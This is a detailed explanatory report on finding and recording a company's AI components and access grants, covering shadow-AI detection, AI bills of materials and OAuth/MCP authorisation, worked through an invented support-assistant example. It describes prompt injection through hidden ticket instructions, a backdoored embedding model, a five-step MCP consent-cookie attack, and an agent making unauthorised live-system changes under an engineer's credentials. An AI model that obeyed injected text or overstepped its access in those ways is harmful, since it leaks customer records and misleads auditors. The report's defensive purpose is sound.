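Scans of code and containers find the libraries. A container packages a program with the other software it needs, and a scanner can list its contents. In the invented example, a scan would find the library that A uses to unpack files. Only A can run that scan, because D has no copy of A's code. Scans are less reliable at identifying which AI service a program uses. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that most agents and AI programming kits let the user redirect requests by changing one setting outside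 the code. A program that contains OpenAI's library may therefore be sending its requests to a reseller.

A cloud inventory lists what is running in a company's cloud account, including anything nobody declared. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a test of this on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. An automated check found four active models in a workspace and compared them with the company's AI register. One of them, a classifier that had gone into production after additional training, was missing from the register and had no recorded owner or training history. The test is better evidence that the comparison works than that companies often have such gaps, because it covered one workspace and the classifier's name begins with "acme", a common placeholder for a made-up company. The check also covered only one region of Amazon's cloud, so it would have missed a model in another region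 or in an account that nobody thought to query.

Logs of outbound network traffic can reveal services that nobody officially bought or installed. The usual products compare the addresses in the log with a catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, but Canale and Soulis note that the product can't discover one that isn't in it. The logs also omit laptops outside the company network and models that run entirely on a laptop. They cannot distinguish an approved program from an employee's own script if both call the same provider. In the invented example, D's log would show traffic to A but none to M, because A's servers call M. A log also misses services that weren't used during the period it covers. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital chatbot that silently switches to a general model when its medical model is unavailable. If the medical model had worked all month, that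 month's log would not show the general model.

To find what network logs miss, Canale and Soulis built a program that examines the laptop itself. It combines information about the laptop's connections, installed software, configuration and recent activity. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary programs, five times each. It found every agent in most of the runs. It did not flag any of the programs that behaved exactly like an agent but connected to an ordinary service, whereas two simpler rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of them. But when an agent ran only occasionally, a scan caught it about one time in three.

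The workstation also had a commercial coding agent, Claude Code, which left six kinds of trace, including an installed extension and a folder of past projects. A short home-made script that did similar things left two kinds, a connection to the model provider and a command window the script had opened. Canale and Soulis were testing their own program on one machine, so the results indicate what traces exist but not how many agents a company would find. They do suggest that agents employees write are much harder to find than agents they download.

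Sign-in and consent logs show which applications staff have connected to the company's accounts, who approved each one and when. At R, D would find A's assistant and perhaps a note-taking tool that somebody tried last year and forgot. Checking these logs is probably the quickest way to find connections to the records D cares about most. The logs don't show tools that staff use with private accounts, or keys that somebody copied by hand from one program into another. Those need a separate search. R's log would also show A but not M or C.

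Interviews with staff come last so that the interviewer can ask about anything the other searches left unexplained. Staff can describe trial projects, private accounts and what a tool is for, none of which logs record. It probably helps to ask about tasks ("How do you deal with a very long complaint?") before asking about AI, since people may not think of a familiar tool as AI or may not want to admit to using it.

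All six can miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to a product already in use. Sheh and Geappen give the example of a tablet for medical notes that gains an AI-based predictive keyboard in an update, which a user may not notice at first. Suppose, in the invented example, that R adds a button that summarises a customer's history using an outside company's model. D's records now go to a company that D has never heard of. D has no new contract and perhaps no new charge. Its code and cloud account are unchanged, its network log still shows traffic to R, and nobody had to approve a new application. A support agent may mention the button in an interview, but won't know which company runs the model. The Coalition for Secure AI tells executives to look for AI in their vendors' services as well as in their own systems. In practice, this means reading release notes and administrator settings, and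 asking the supplier.

### How much AI use goes undeclared

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,000 people around the world. According to Canale and Soulis's account of the results, 58% of employees regularly used AI tools at work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. Some 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it. Breaking a rule can also mean misusing an approved tool, so the 44% does not measure the use of unapproved tools. Interviews may also miss some AI use, since somebody who conceals it from a manager may well conceal it from an interviewer the manager has sent.

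In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, conducted by the Ponemon Institute, one in five organisations reported a breach involving AI that staff used without approval, and 37% had policies for managing AI or detecting such use. The study covered only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to companies in general.

The security company Snyk examined machines rather than surveying people. In 2026, it found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of nearly 10,000 developers' environments, and some of these servers were missing from their company's central inventory. An installed server may have been approved, so the percentage is not a rate of undeclared use. Snyk also reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. This figure is the closest to what D would like to know, but the sample was made up of customers for Snyk's own discovery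 product, who may have bought it because they suspected a problem.

KPMG, IBM and Snyk all sell services that a company might buy after reading such figures. The results are still good evidence that undeclared use is common, because a survey, a breach study and a scan of machines all led to the same conclusion. However, D cannot work out the size of its own gap from any of them.

### Estimating what the search missed

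D can make its own estimate from the overlap between two sources. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. If most of the second group are marked, the first catch must have included most of the population. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the same reasoning to two people separately searching for papers to include in a survey, a situation very close to D's.

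Suppose one source finds 40 components, another finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The first source has then found 24 of the second source's 30, or 80%. If those 30 are typical of all components, the first source has found 80% of everything, and 40 is 80% of 50. With n1 and n2 for the numbers that the two sources found, m for the overlap and N for the estimated total, the formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

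The combined list holds 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 components, so both sources have missed about four.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common adjustment, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to count patients, adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 49.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 and an approximate 95% range of 44 to 55. D already has 46 components, so it may be missing between zero and nine.

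The Dutch study lists four conditions for the method. The population must be fixed, which for D means using the same boundary and the same period for both searches. D must also be able to recognise a component that appears in both lists. This is hard when an invoice names the reseller and a network log names the model provider. If D fails to recognise four of the 24 matches, m falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 60, even though the number of components has not changed.

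The other two conditions are that the sources work independently and that every component is equally easy to find. D is more likely to break these than the others, which usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are ten more components that neither source can detect, such as features that suppliers have added to existing products. The true total is then 60, but the formula still gives 50 because the ten appear in neither list and so don't change n1, n2 or m.

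Contracts and invoices would be an especially bad pair, because a paid service usually leaves both and a free one leaves neither. The two lists would overlap almost completely, and D would conclude that it had found nearly everything. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the doctors who record a case in the French hospital database are often also responsible for reporting it to the other sources. A case in one source is therefore more likely to be in another, and the estimate comes out too low. Components that are hard for everybody to find, such as an employee's home-made script, have much the same effect.

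D needs a third list to test whether two lists are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains, and the French review strongly recommends using at least three. Suppose the third list comes from interviews and has 20 components, ten of which are in the contracts and ten in the invoices. If contracts and invoices were independent, about five of the 20 would be in both. If nine are, D should treat the two as a single source and compare them with a different one, such as a network log.

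D should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate well above the combined list is a good reason to keep searching, but one that matches the list doesn't prove that the search is complete. The components that only one source found can also suggest where to look next. In the example with 40 and 30 components, the second source found six that the first had missed. If most of those six are free tools, D should search the consent logs before it reads more contracts.

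## Recording the components in an AI bill of materials

The searches give D a combined list of names from invoices, logs and interviews. If somebody reports a flaw in a particular model, D must be able to tell whether it uses that model, and an entry such as "A's embedding model" is too vague for this. Each component needs a record that identifies it uniquely, in a format that a program can compare with lists of known flaws. A model's record also needs details that an SBOM has no fields for, such as the model's training data.

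### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 cybersecurity agencies published their list of contents for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. ANSSI credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls each item of information an element and groups 50 elements into seven clusters.

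| Cluster | Elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date, format and the tool that produced it |
| System | 9 | The assembled AI system, including its producer, components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, content, source, sensitivity, hash and licence |
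| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The models cluster applies to each model separately. In the invented example, A would fill it in once for M's language model and once for the embedding model, which makes 26 entries. A could complete most of the embedding model's entries from its file and documentation, but would depend on M for many of the language model's entries.

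### The elements that matter most for security

Suppose, in the invented example, a researcher reports that somebody has planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) in a public embedding model. D wants to know whether its assistant contains that model, but it can't rely on the name because publishers reuse and shorten names. The G7 group therefore asks for at least one identifier that a program can look up in a database. One common kind is the package URL, a standard string containing the registry, publisher, name and version. If a model has several identifiers, the record should list them all.

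The hash then shows whether A's file is the one in the researcher's report. A tampered copy can keep the original's name and version, but its hash will differ. The G7 group and CISA's guidance for general software use the same words to define the hash, as a value computed from an "executable component artifact". This phrase fits a model badly because a model is mostly weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a separate program loads. The group's example clarifies the definition by listing the weights or the model file as things to hash. Because a model often comes as several files, and hashing different files gives different values, the record should identify the file each hash belongs to.

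Even if the hashes differ, the model may have inherited the backdoor, because someone may have made it by training the faulty model further. To check this, D needs the model's lineage. The G7 list has no separate element for lineage. It belongs in the model description, along with capabilities and known limitations, where a supplier will probably write it as prose. The dependency relationship is a better place for it, because this element can record that one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it, and a program can follow such links from a faulty model to its descendants. CISA's general definition of the element covers only inclusion. The G7 version is easy to miss because it is in the metadata cluster, which is supposed to describe the record and not the components.

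The producer is the party D would ask about the backdoor. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, so that a recipient can distinguish components with the same name. The G7 group allows several, and suggests listing the companies involved in the original training and in any later training. For Composer 2, the G7 field could list both Cursor and Moonshot AI. Under CISA's rule, Cursor would be the only producer, and Moonshot would appear only if its Kimi model had its own record. D can use either kind of record, but a program that merges them needs to accept more than one producer per component.

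If the assistant contains the faulty model, D needs to know what the model's output feeds into. The G7 element that records this is the system data flow, which can also name the protocols agents use to communicate with one another. In the invented example, it would show that A's application sends ticket text to M and fetches records from R. The group accepts a link or a written description, though, so A could meet the request with a diagram that only a person can read.

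### Credentials, permissions and autonomy

None of the 50 elements records an individual credential or permission. Access controls appear only as an example of security controls, alongside encryption, physical controls and about a dozen others. In the invented example, A could truthfully enter "access controls and API authentication" without revealing that it stores a token that gives access to all of D's tickets.

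The G7 group also considered adding an element for autonomy, meaning how far an AI system makes decisions by itself. It recognised that this could help assess the impact of a damaging compromise, especially as agents develop. It decided against adding the element, partly because jurisdictions may address autonomy differently, for example through safety requirements.

Because of this omission, quite different assistants can have similar records. For example, A might sell one version of its assistant that drafts refunds for a person to approve and another that issues them directly. Both could contain the same model, libraries and refund tool. Either record could list the tool, since the group gives "tools used by the AI system" as an example of infrastructure software, but no element covers whether a person has to approve a refund before the tool issues it.

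### A shorter list, and the case for a longer one

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, published the most detailed criticism of the G7 list a month after it came out. Friedman led work on SBOMs at two US government agencies. Friedman and Leiserson welcome many of the list's elements, which they count as 48, although the G7 document's own lists add up to 50. They object to the name "minimum elements" because they find it hard to see how a list can set a minimum when, as the G7 group states, its elements are not mandatory. The original SBOM list of 2021, by contrast, set out what its authors considered necessary.

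They also consider some elements too open-ended, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties". Experts may have to agree on a vocabulary before two suppliers fill these in the same way. A third complaint is that government agencies wrote the G7 list without the broad participation behind the original SBOM list, which came out of open discussions with software companies, researchers and open-source developers.

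The complaint about optional elements seems the weakest of these. CISA's general SBOM elements don't create new requirements either, and a voluntary list becomes binding on a supplier once a buyer copies it into a contract. The complaint about vague elements is harder to answer, because putting them in a contract would not make them more specific. If A promised D a description of its security controls and delivered only the word "encryption", D would struggle to prove that A had broken the contract.

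Friedman and Leiserson offer a shorter list of 23 fields as a starting point for discussion. They consider 18 a workable foundation and the other five harder to standardise.

| | Foundation | Harder to standardise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage, documentation | Role in the system |
| Dataset | Name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, documentation | Origin, lineage, country of origin, processing history |

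An integrity reference is usually a hash, but it can be another way to identify an exact version. Friedman and Leiserson allow alternatives because some datasets are very large or are collections of documents in a shared folder. In the invented example, D's help pages in A's index would count as a dataset, since the list covers material for retrieval as well as for training. A single hash of all the pages would go out of date whenever somebody corrected a sentence.

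The shorter list improves on the G7's in one respect, by having separate fields for a model's supplier (whoever the user obtained it from) and its origin (the organisation that created it). Cursor used Moonshot's model through Fireworks AI, so Fireworks AI would be the supplier and Moonshot the origin. If an intruder altered the model on the host's systems, the creator's copy would still be intact, and investigators relying on a record that named only the creator would go to the wrong company.

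The 23 fields supplement a full SBOM, which should include the software that connects an agent to its tools. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that even then an AIBOM cannot capture what a system is doing at a given moment, partly because some agents exist only for the length of a task and act with delegated authority. They also propose that buyers require suppliers to keep such an inventory.

The argument for a longer list is that a component's identity doesn't settle every question about its safety. If a stranger sends D a ticket with hidden instructions, the attack can succeed even when the model's name, hash and lineage are correct. D would want to know what A does to filter such text, which can be recorded in the G7 list's security cluster. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), lists controls against prompt injection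 (hidden instructions of this kind) among the G7 list's additions to an ordinary SBOM. The shorter list leaves out security controls until there is an agreed way to describe them, and it has no field for data flows.

IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* presents the list's breadth as leverage for buyers. An administrator can point to the list when asking a vendor which models a product uses, what data they were trained on and which weaknesses are known. The magazine highlights the element that links to databases of known vulnerabilities, because companies often lack this information when they decide which AI components to update. A supplier may have to collect much of the material anyway. Friedman and Leiserson note that the EU's AI Act already requires technical documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods and datasets.

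D could use both lists in the same request. It could insist on the 18 foundation fields, because a missing hash or version is easy to notice, and use the G7's data flow and security elements as questions to discuss with A. D would then benefit from the longer list without treating a vague answer as a completed field.

### Why the general SBOM standard has no AI fields

CISA and its partners published their general SBOM elements on 29 July 2026, eleven weeks after the G7 list. Nine of their 17 data fields describe the SBOM document, and the other eight describe each component. None is specific to AI, although most of the agencies behind the G7 list also signed the CISA document.

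CISA's stated reason is that the 17 fields are a baseline for all software, including AI, and that additions for particular kinds of software belong in other documents. It says that model cards and data cards, the summaries developers publish with models and datasets, may contain useful supply chain information, but that discussions about uses and possible fields are continuing. Cloud operators change their services so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both sender and recipient, and CISA also leaves the solution to this problem to future work.

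The two documents therefore don't conflict. The G7 group describes its elements as additions to a general SBOM, and CISA says that any effort at transparency should begin with the general fields. But D has to ask for the AI elements by name. If it asks A only for an SBOM that meets the 2026 minimum elements, A can comply without mentioning lineage or training data. CISA also lets an SBOM exclude files that aren't code, so A could presumably leave out a dataset altogether.

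### How two formats represent the same parts

The G7 group and CISA specify what information a record should contain but leave the file layout to data formats. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and OWASP, a software security foundation, introduced CycloneDX. Both are international standards that programs and people can read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) finds their core abilities comparable and says that organisations usually choose between them according to their priorities. The two formats differ somewhat more for AI systems.

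| Part of the invented assistant | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | A package with extra fields for AI, such as training information, test scores and limitations | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with a model card attached |
| Its training dataset | A package with extra fields for datasets, joined to the model by a "trained on" relationship | A component of the type "data", to which the model card can refer |
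| M's hosted language model | No dedicated entry for a running service, so A would describe it as a package and name M as the supplier | An entry in a separate list of services, with the provider, its addresses and the direction of data flows |

CycloneDX suits D's purpose better in the last row, because much of the invented assistant consists of services that other companies run. A service entry can also state whether callers must authenticate, but it has no field for what a caller's token permits. A could list M's model a second time, as a component, to attach a model card. The two entries would then need a link so that nobody counts them as two models. SPDX does better on autonomy, because its AI fields include one for whether a system can act without human involvement, the property that the G7 group left out.

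*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, criticizes both CycloneDX and SPDX. It says that CycloneDX has no way to show how datasets relate to one another or whether developers used a dataset for training or testing. The distinction between training and test data matters for security because a saboteur could change what the model does by altering its training data, or hide a fault from the developers by altering its test data. *TAIBOM* also objects that SPDX treats a dataset as a generic file or package, without a field for its role. That objection seems to fit older versions of SPDX better than version 3.0, which has fields specifically for datasets.

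People can add fields to a format when it lacks information they need. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes how a project for secure research facilities extended CycloneDX 1.5 to record a model's hash, the sources and access conditions of its training data, and the settings under which it runs. The extended files still passed CycloneDX's validators. However, a recipient's program may accept such a file but ignore the added fields because it wasn't written to interpret them.

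*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared its own list of AI security evidence, field by field, with CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0. It found minimal overlap with CycloneDX and uses SPDX as its main export format. Both formats lacked explicit places for some of the evidence, including the rules for how a program may load a model file. These rules matter because a malicious model file can run code when opened. The comparison measures how well each format fits that one list, so it is weak evidence about which is better in general.

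According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), several partly incompatible standards confuse developers, and AIBOMs remain uncommon because people don't know about them and lack mature, easy tools. CISA advises accepting any widely used format that works with others. D could convert everything it receives into one format for searching, but it should keep the original files because conversion may drop fields.

### A record for the invented embedding model

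A runs the embedding model on its own machines, so it can compute the hash and fill in most of the record. The record below combines fields from the G7 list and Friedman and Leiserson's list.

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Name and version | helpdesk-embed 2.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:huggingface/publisher-p/helpdesk-embed@4be1c7 (shortened) |
| Hash | SHA-256 of the weights file: 7c0e…91fa (shortened) |
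| Producer | P |
| Supplier | Hugging Face, from which A downloaded the file on 9 March 2026 |
| Role | Turns questions and help pages into numbers for the search |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Included in | A's support assistant, version 5.3 |
| Derived from | **Unknown to A.** P's model card does not mention an earlier model |
| Author and date of this record | A, 2 June 2026 |

Because A entered "unknown" instead of leaving the "derived from" line blank, D won't assume that P trained the model from scratch. When the researcher reports the backdoor, D can compare hashes and confirm within minutes that A's weights file is not the faulty one. D also knows that it still has to find out whether P built its model on the faulty file.

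The 2021 SBOM list had a single category for known unknowns. CISA has now split it because organisations found it ambiguous. An SBOM's author is now expected to state whether they lack a fact or are withholding it. In this record A lacks the fact, so "unknown" is correct even if P is keeping the lineage secret. D should therefore not assume that an "unknown" fact can't be found out. It is useful to note who probably has the answer, since pressing A won't help if only P knows. Friedman and Leiserson expect such gaps to be most common for the biggest commercial models. They still want the fields on the list, partly because a visible gap may put pressure on suppliers to fill it.

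### Generating records automatically

Writing such a record by hand is impractical for hundreds of components. An OWASP project offers a generator that needs only the name or address of a model on Hugging Face. It collects the model's public metadata, model card, licence and configuration and arranges them as a CycloneDX file. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used this generator on a large number of models and checked whether each file was readable and had the expected sections. A file can pass such a check and still contain the publisher's mistakes from the model card. In the invented example, the generator could have saved A some work, but it would not have found the missing lineage, because the model card doesn't mention any.

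A company that trains its own models has better sources. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that builds on MLflow, a platform where developers record each training run with its settings, test scores and resulting model version. The user writes a configuration file that lists the fields to fill and, for each field, the sources to try in order of preference. AIGen can draw on MLflow, code and documentation at GitHub, dataset descriptions at Kaggle and model pages at Hugging Face. If one source fails or has nothing, AIGen tries the next.

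AIGen copies settings and scores directly. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, it has a language model read the training code and documentation and write a summary. If a file is too long for the language model to read at once, AIGen splits it into overlapping pieces and processes them in turn. The language model can run on the company's own machines, which keeps private code away from outside services. AIGen then writes the results as an SPDX 3.0 file and validates it. If required fields are missing, AIGen continues and logs them for a person to complete later. Where a licence is unclear, it enters SPDX's value for "no assertion" instead of guessing.

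Pepe and colleagues tried AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one that analyses X-ray images for signs of COVID and one that predicts air quality. AIGen produced 124 fields, of which they rated 59% perfect and 32% good, meaning only minor omissions. The remaining 11 or so had serious gaps or false statements. Settings and scores copied from MLflow were consistently perfect. Most of the problems were in the prose fields. The summaries were often accurate when the code or documentation was explicit, but the language model sometimes made things up or lost the context between two pieces of a long file. The "limitations" field often needed information that was missing from all the sources. For example, the code may show how developers trained a model on X-rays, but not that the model performs badly on images from a different hospital's machine.

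The 91% figure is probably optimistic. Pepe and colleagues added MLflow to the eight projects themselves, so the structured data was in place before AIGen started, and they also rated the results. They describe the evaluation as preliminary and plan to repeat it with a partner company's real systems. The average also doesn't distinguish between missing and invented entries, though an invented sentence about a model's limitations is harder to notice than an empty field. Users of such a generator should therefore mark which entries a language model wrote and check those first.

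In the invented example, publisher P could use AIGen and pass the result to A. But A could not use AIGen to document how M trained its language model, because A has none of the training runs, code or datasets that AIGen needs as input.

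## Listing who and what can reach each component

A bill of materials doesn't list individual permissions, so D needs a second list for its invented assistant, with one record for each access grant. Most of the facts have to come from whoever issued or holds the credential.

### The record for one access grant

According to *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an access decision depends on who is asking, the action, the resource, and conditions such as the time or the sensitivity of the data. These details are enough to decide whether to allow a request, but to assess or stop the theft of a credential, D also has to know where the credential is, how long it works and who can cancel it. The table shows a completed record for the token that A's assistant uses at R.

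| Field | Entry (all invented) | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A's support assistant | R, A |
| Resource | D's customer records at R | R |
| Action | Read | R |
| Scope held | All 200,000 records, every field | R |
| Scope needed | Identity and order history of the customer who is asking | A and D together |
| Issuer | R, after approval by D's administrator | R |
| Where the credential is stored | Token store in A's account at C | A |
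| Expiry | Access token after one hour; refresh token unknown to D | R |
| Who can revoke it | D's administrator, R, A | R |

"Scope held" should include any conditions on the right, because a right to issue refunds of up to €50 is very different from an unlimited one. "Scope needed" takes the most work because no system can export it. Someone has to decide what the assistant is for and compare that with what R allows.

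### Who and what can hold a grant

A company's list of user accounts covers only some of the holders of access rights. A key or token is strictly a credential, not a holder, but anyone with a copy can usually act as the person or system it was issued to, so each key or token needs its own entry.

| Kind of holder | Example (all invented) | What D could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person | D's administrator at R | Rights that come from belonging to a group |
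| Service account, which a program uses to log in | The account with which A's application reads the document index | Other programs that use the same account |
| API key | The key with which A's application calls M's model | Copies in code and configuration files |
| OAuth token | A's token for D's tickets | The place where A keeps it |
| Supplier's support staff | The engineer's account that administers A's cloud account | The whole entry, because D has no list of A's staff |
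| Agent acting for a user | A version of the assistant that issues refunds for D's employees | The agent itself, if the log names only the employee |
| Tool server | A program that offers "look up this order" to an agent | The server's own credential for R |

The agent's entry matters especially when something goes wrong. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* gives the example of an agent that uses an engineer's credentials to make unauthorised changes to a company's live systems. The engineer then appears responsible because the changes are logged under their name. If the agent had its own account, the logs would at least show that the changes came from the agent.

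### How an OAuth grant works

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind these tokens, defines four roles. In the invented example, D is the resource owner and A's application is the client. R fills the other two roles with its authorisation server, which issues tokens, and its resource server, which holds the records. The usual procedure has six steps.

1. D's administrator chooses to connect the assistant to R. A's application sends the administrator's browser to R with a list of the scopes it wants.
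2. R checks who the administrator is and displays the consent screen.
3. If the administrator approves, R sends the browser back to A with an authorisation code.
4. A's server sends the code directly to R and proves its own identity. R returns an access token and, if it chooses, a refresh token.
5. A's application presents the access token with each request, and R checks the token before it returns a record.
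6. When the access token expires, A sends R the refresh token and receives a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token.

D's administrator never sees a token, because the browser carries only the code, which A's server exchanges directly with R for the token. Hardt counts this as a security benefit, since a token that passed through the browser could leak to others. When the client runs on a web server, its tokens stay on that server, where the resource owner cannot access them. Nothing in the six steps requires A to tell D or R which server that is, so it is normal for D not to know. The older practice was worse because D would have given A a password, and could have revoked A's access only by changing that password for every other application that used it.

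If D records only that the access token expires after an hour, it will underestimate the damage a thief could do. A thief who has the refresh token may be able to get a new access token every hour. R may also demand proof that the request comes from A, but A may well keep that proof in the same store. *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack* (Harika, 2025) reports that the thief in the Drift case took refresh tokens.

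D's administrator can usually cancel the grant in R's console. A can also cancel it by telling R that it no longer needs a token, using the method that *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised. The token should stop working immediately, but a late draft of that standard by Lodderstedt allowed for a delay while the cancellation reaches all of the issuer's servers. The issuer's policy also determines whether cancelling one token cancels related ones, so D should ask R in advance whether cancelling the access token also disables the refresh token.

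D has to revoke the grants at R and T separately. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes a standard request that a company's incident software could send to an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. The proposal was a draft as of February 2026, and a company would still need a list of issuers to send the request to.

### How an agent gets authority through MCP

In the invented example, if A rebuilds the assistant as an agent that reaches R through a tool server, D has two grants to record: the agent's permission to use the tool server and the tool server's permission to use R.

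Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the agent gets permission to use a tool server on another machine. The agent's program first sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses the request and replies with directions to an authorisation server and, ideally, the scopes that the request needs. The program identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a consent page in the user's browser. If the user approves, the program receives an access token for that tool server. The tool server must check that each token it receives is meant for it, and must not pass the token on to another service. The tool server therefore needs a separate credential for R to read D's records, and that credential may allow much more than the agent's token does.

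These rules are optional, and they don't apply to a tool server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates with it directly. That server takes its credentials from the machine's settings, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the program that started it. D therefore can't find a token for the agent's access to the server in an issuer's console, so somebody has to check the machine itself.

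An agent's authority can also grow after the first approval. If the agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the tool server replies with a list of the missing scopes. The agent's program is supposed to request a new token that combines those scopes with all the ones it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation considers this useful for long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed, but a scope that the agent needed only once may stay in its token for months. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a similar build-up in tool servers, which request more scopes for new features and keep them after developers retire those features.

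The first approval may be too broad. If the tool server's refusal doesn't specify scopes, the agent's program requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol documentation lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

New tools can widen an agent's access without new approval. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official tool server offered more than 90 tools, and that almost all programs that run agents enabled newly added tools automatically. If an update added a tool for deleting a code repository, the agent could use it without the user's knowledge. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that MCP requires the user's consent before a tool runs but leaves enforcement to the program that hosts the agent. Users who habitually click "Always Allow"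 widen the agent's effective permissions without reviewing them. D's record for an agent should therefore include a dated list of its tools and show which ones run without prompting the user.

The July 2026 revision should make some of this easier to trace. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires an agent's program to store its client credentials under the authorisation server that issued them and never to use them with another. A program that complies can supply the "issuer" field of D's record. Programs already in use won't change until their developers update them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software kits at over 400 million a month, so older versions will probably remain in use for some time.

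### The confused deputy problem

An outsider can sometimes trick a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In the invented example, a stranger could do this by submitting a ticket with hidden instructions. The stranger has no access to R, but A's assistant does, so R would receive a valid token and a permitted request, and would return another customer's record.

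*Options, Not Clicks* uses the term "implicit privilege escalation" for the misuse of valid permissions beyond what the user intended. None of the nine fields in the record would reveal it, since every permission is correct. D should therefore also note, for each holder, whose text or requests that holder acts on. A's assistant acts on text or requests from anyone who can open a ticket, which is a good reason to worry about the 200,000 records.

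Model Context Protocol describes a different form of the problem, in which the attacker exploits an old approval. A tool server connects many agents to an outside service but identifies itself to that service as a single application. Suppose a user once approved the tool server on that service, and the service stored a cookie in the user's browser to record the approval.

1. The attacker registers a program with the tool server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
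2. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a new authorisation request.
3. The user clicks. The service recognises the tool server and the cookie, and skips the consent screen.
4. The tool server sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the outside service through the tool server as if they were the user.

The attack requires a shared application identity, open registration of new programs, a cookie that remembers consent, and a tool server that doesn't ask for consent separately for each program. To prevent the attack, the tool server has to show its own consent page for each program first, with the program's name, the scopes and the return address. The Model Context Protocol has also deprecated the form of open registration that the attack uses, but older systems can still use it.

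In this case, the outside service's console would list the tool server as the only approved application. It would not list the attacker's program or any of the legitimate agents behind the server. D can get their names only from whoever runs the tool server.

### Matching the two lists

Every grant gives a holder access to a resource, so D can look for grants by checking both resources and holders. The procedure has four steps.

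1. At each resource, export the permissions: which accounts and applications may do what.
2. At each holder, export the credentials: which keys, tokens and accounts it has, and where it keeps them.
3. Match the two lists.
4. Investigate every entry that appears on one side only.

The exports should come from the same day, because an approval given between them would look like a mismatch. They should also list the rights each member gets through a group, since a group's name doesn't show who is in it. The lists should never contain the tokens themselves, because that would make the spreadsheet another target for theft. Access tokens also change whenever A refreshes them, so it is better to match entries on the issuer, the application's identifier at that issuer and the date of approval.

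The invented assistant has seven grants.

| | Grant (all invented) | In A's records | In D's consoles at R and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant calls M's model | Yes | No |
| 2 | The assistant reads the document index | Yes | No |
| 3 | The assistant reads the token store | Yes | No |
| 4 | A's support-engineer account administers A's cloud account | Yes | No |
| 5 | A's cloud account can read the token store | Yes | No |
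| 6 | One token reads all 200,000 customer records | Only that A holds a token | Yes |
| 7 | Another token reads and writes all 50,000 tickets | Only that A holds a token | Yes |

A's records show grants 1 to 5 and that A holds two tokens, but not what the tokens give access to. This is plausible because, as Hardt notes, a token is usually a string the client cannot interpret. D's consoles show exactly what the assistant may do at R and T, but nothing about the store or the engineer. With the issuers' names and the approval dates, the two companies can match A's two tokens to grants 6 and 7. D then learns that an engineer it has never heard of administers an account from which someone can take both tokens. The later calculation of what each holder could reach requires this match.

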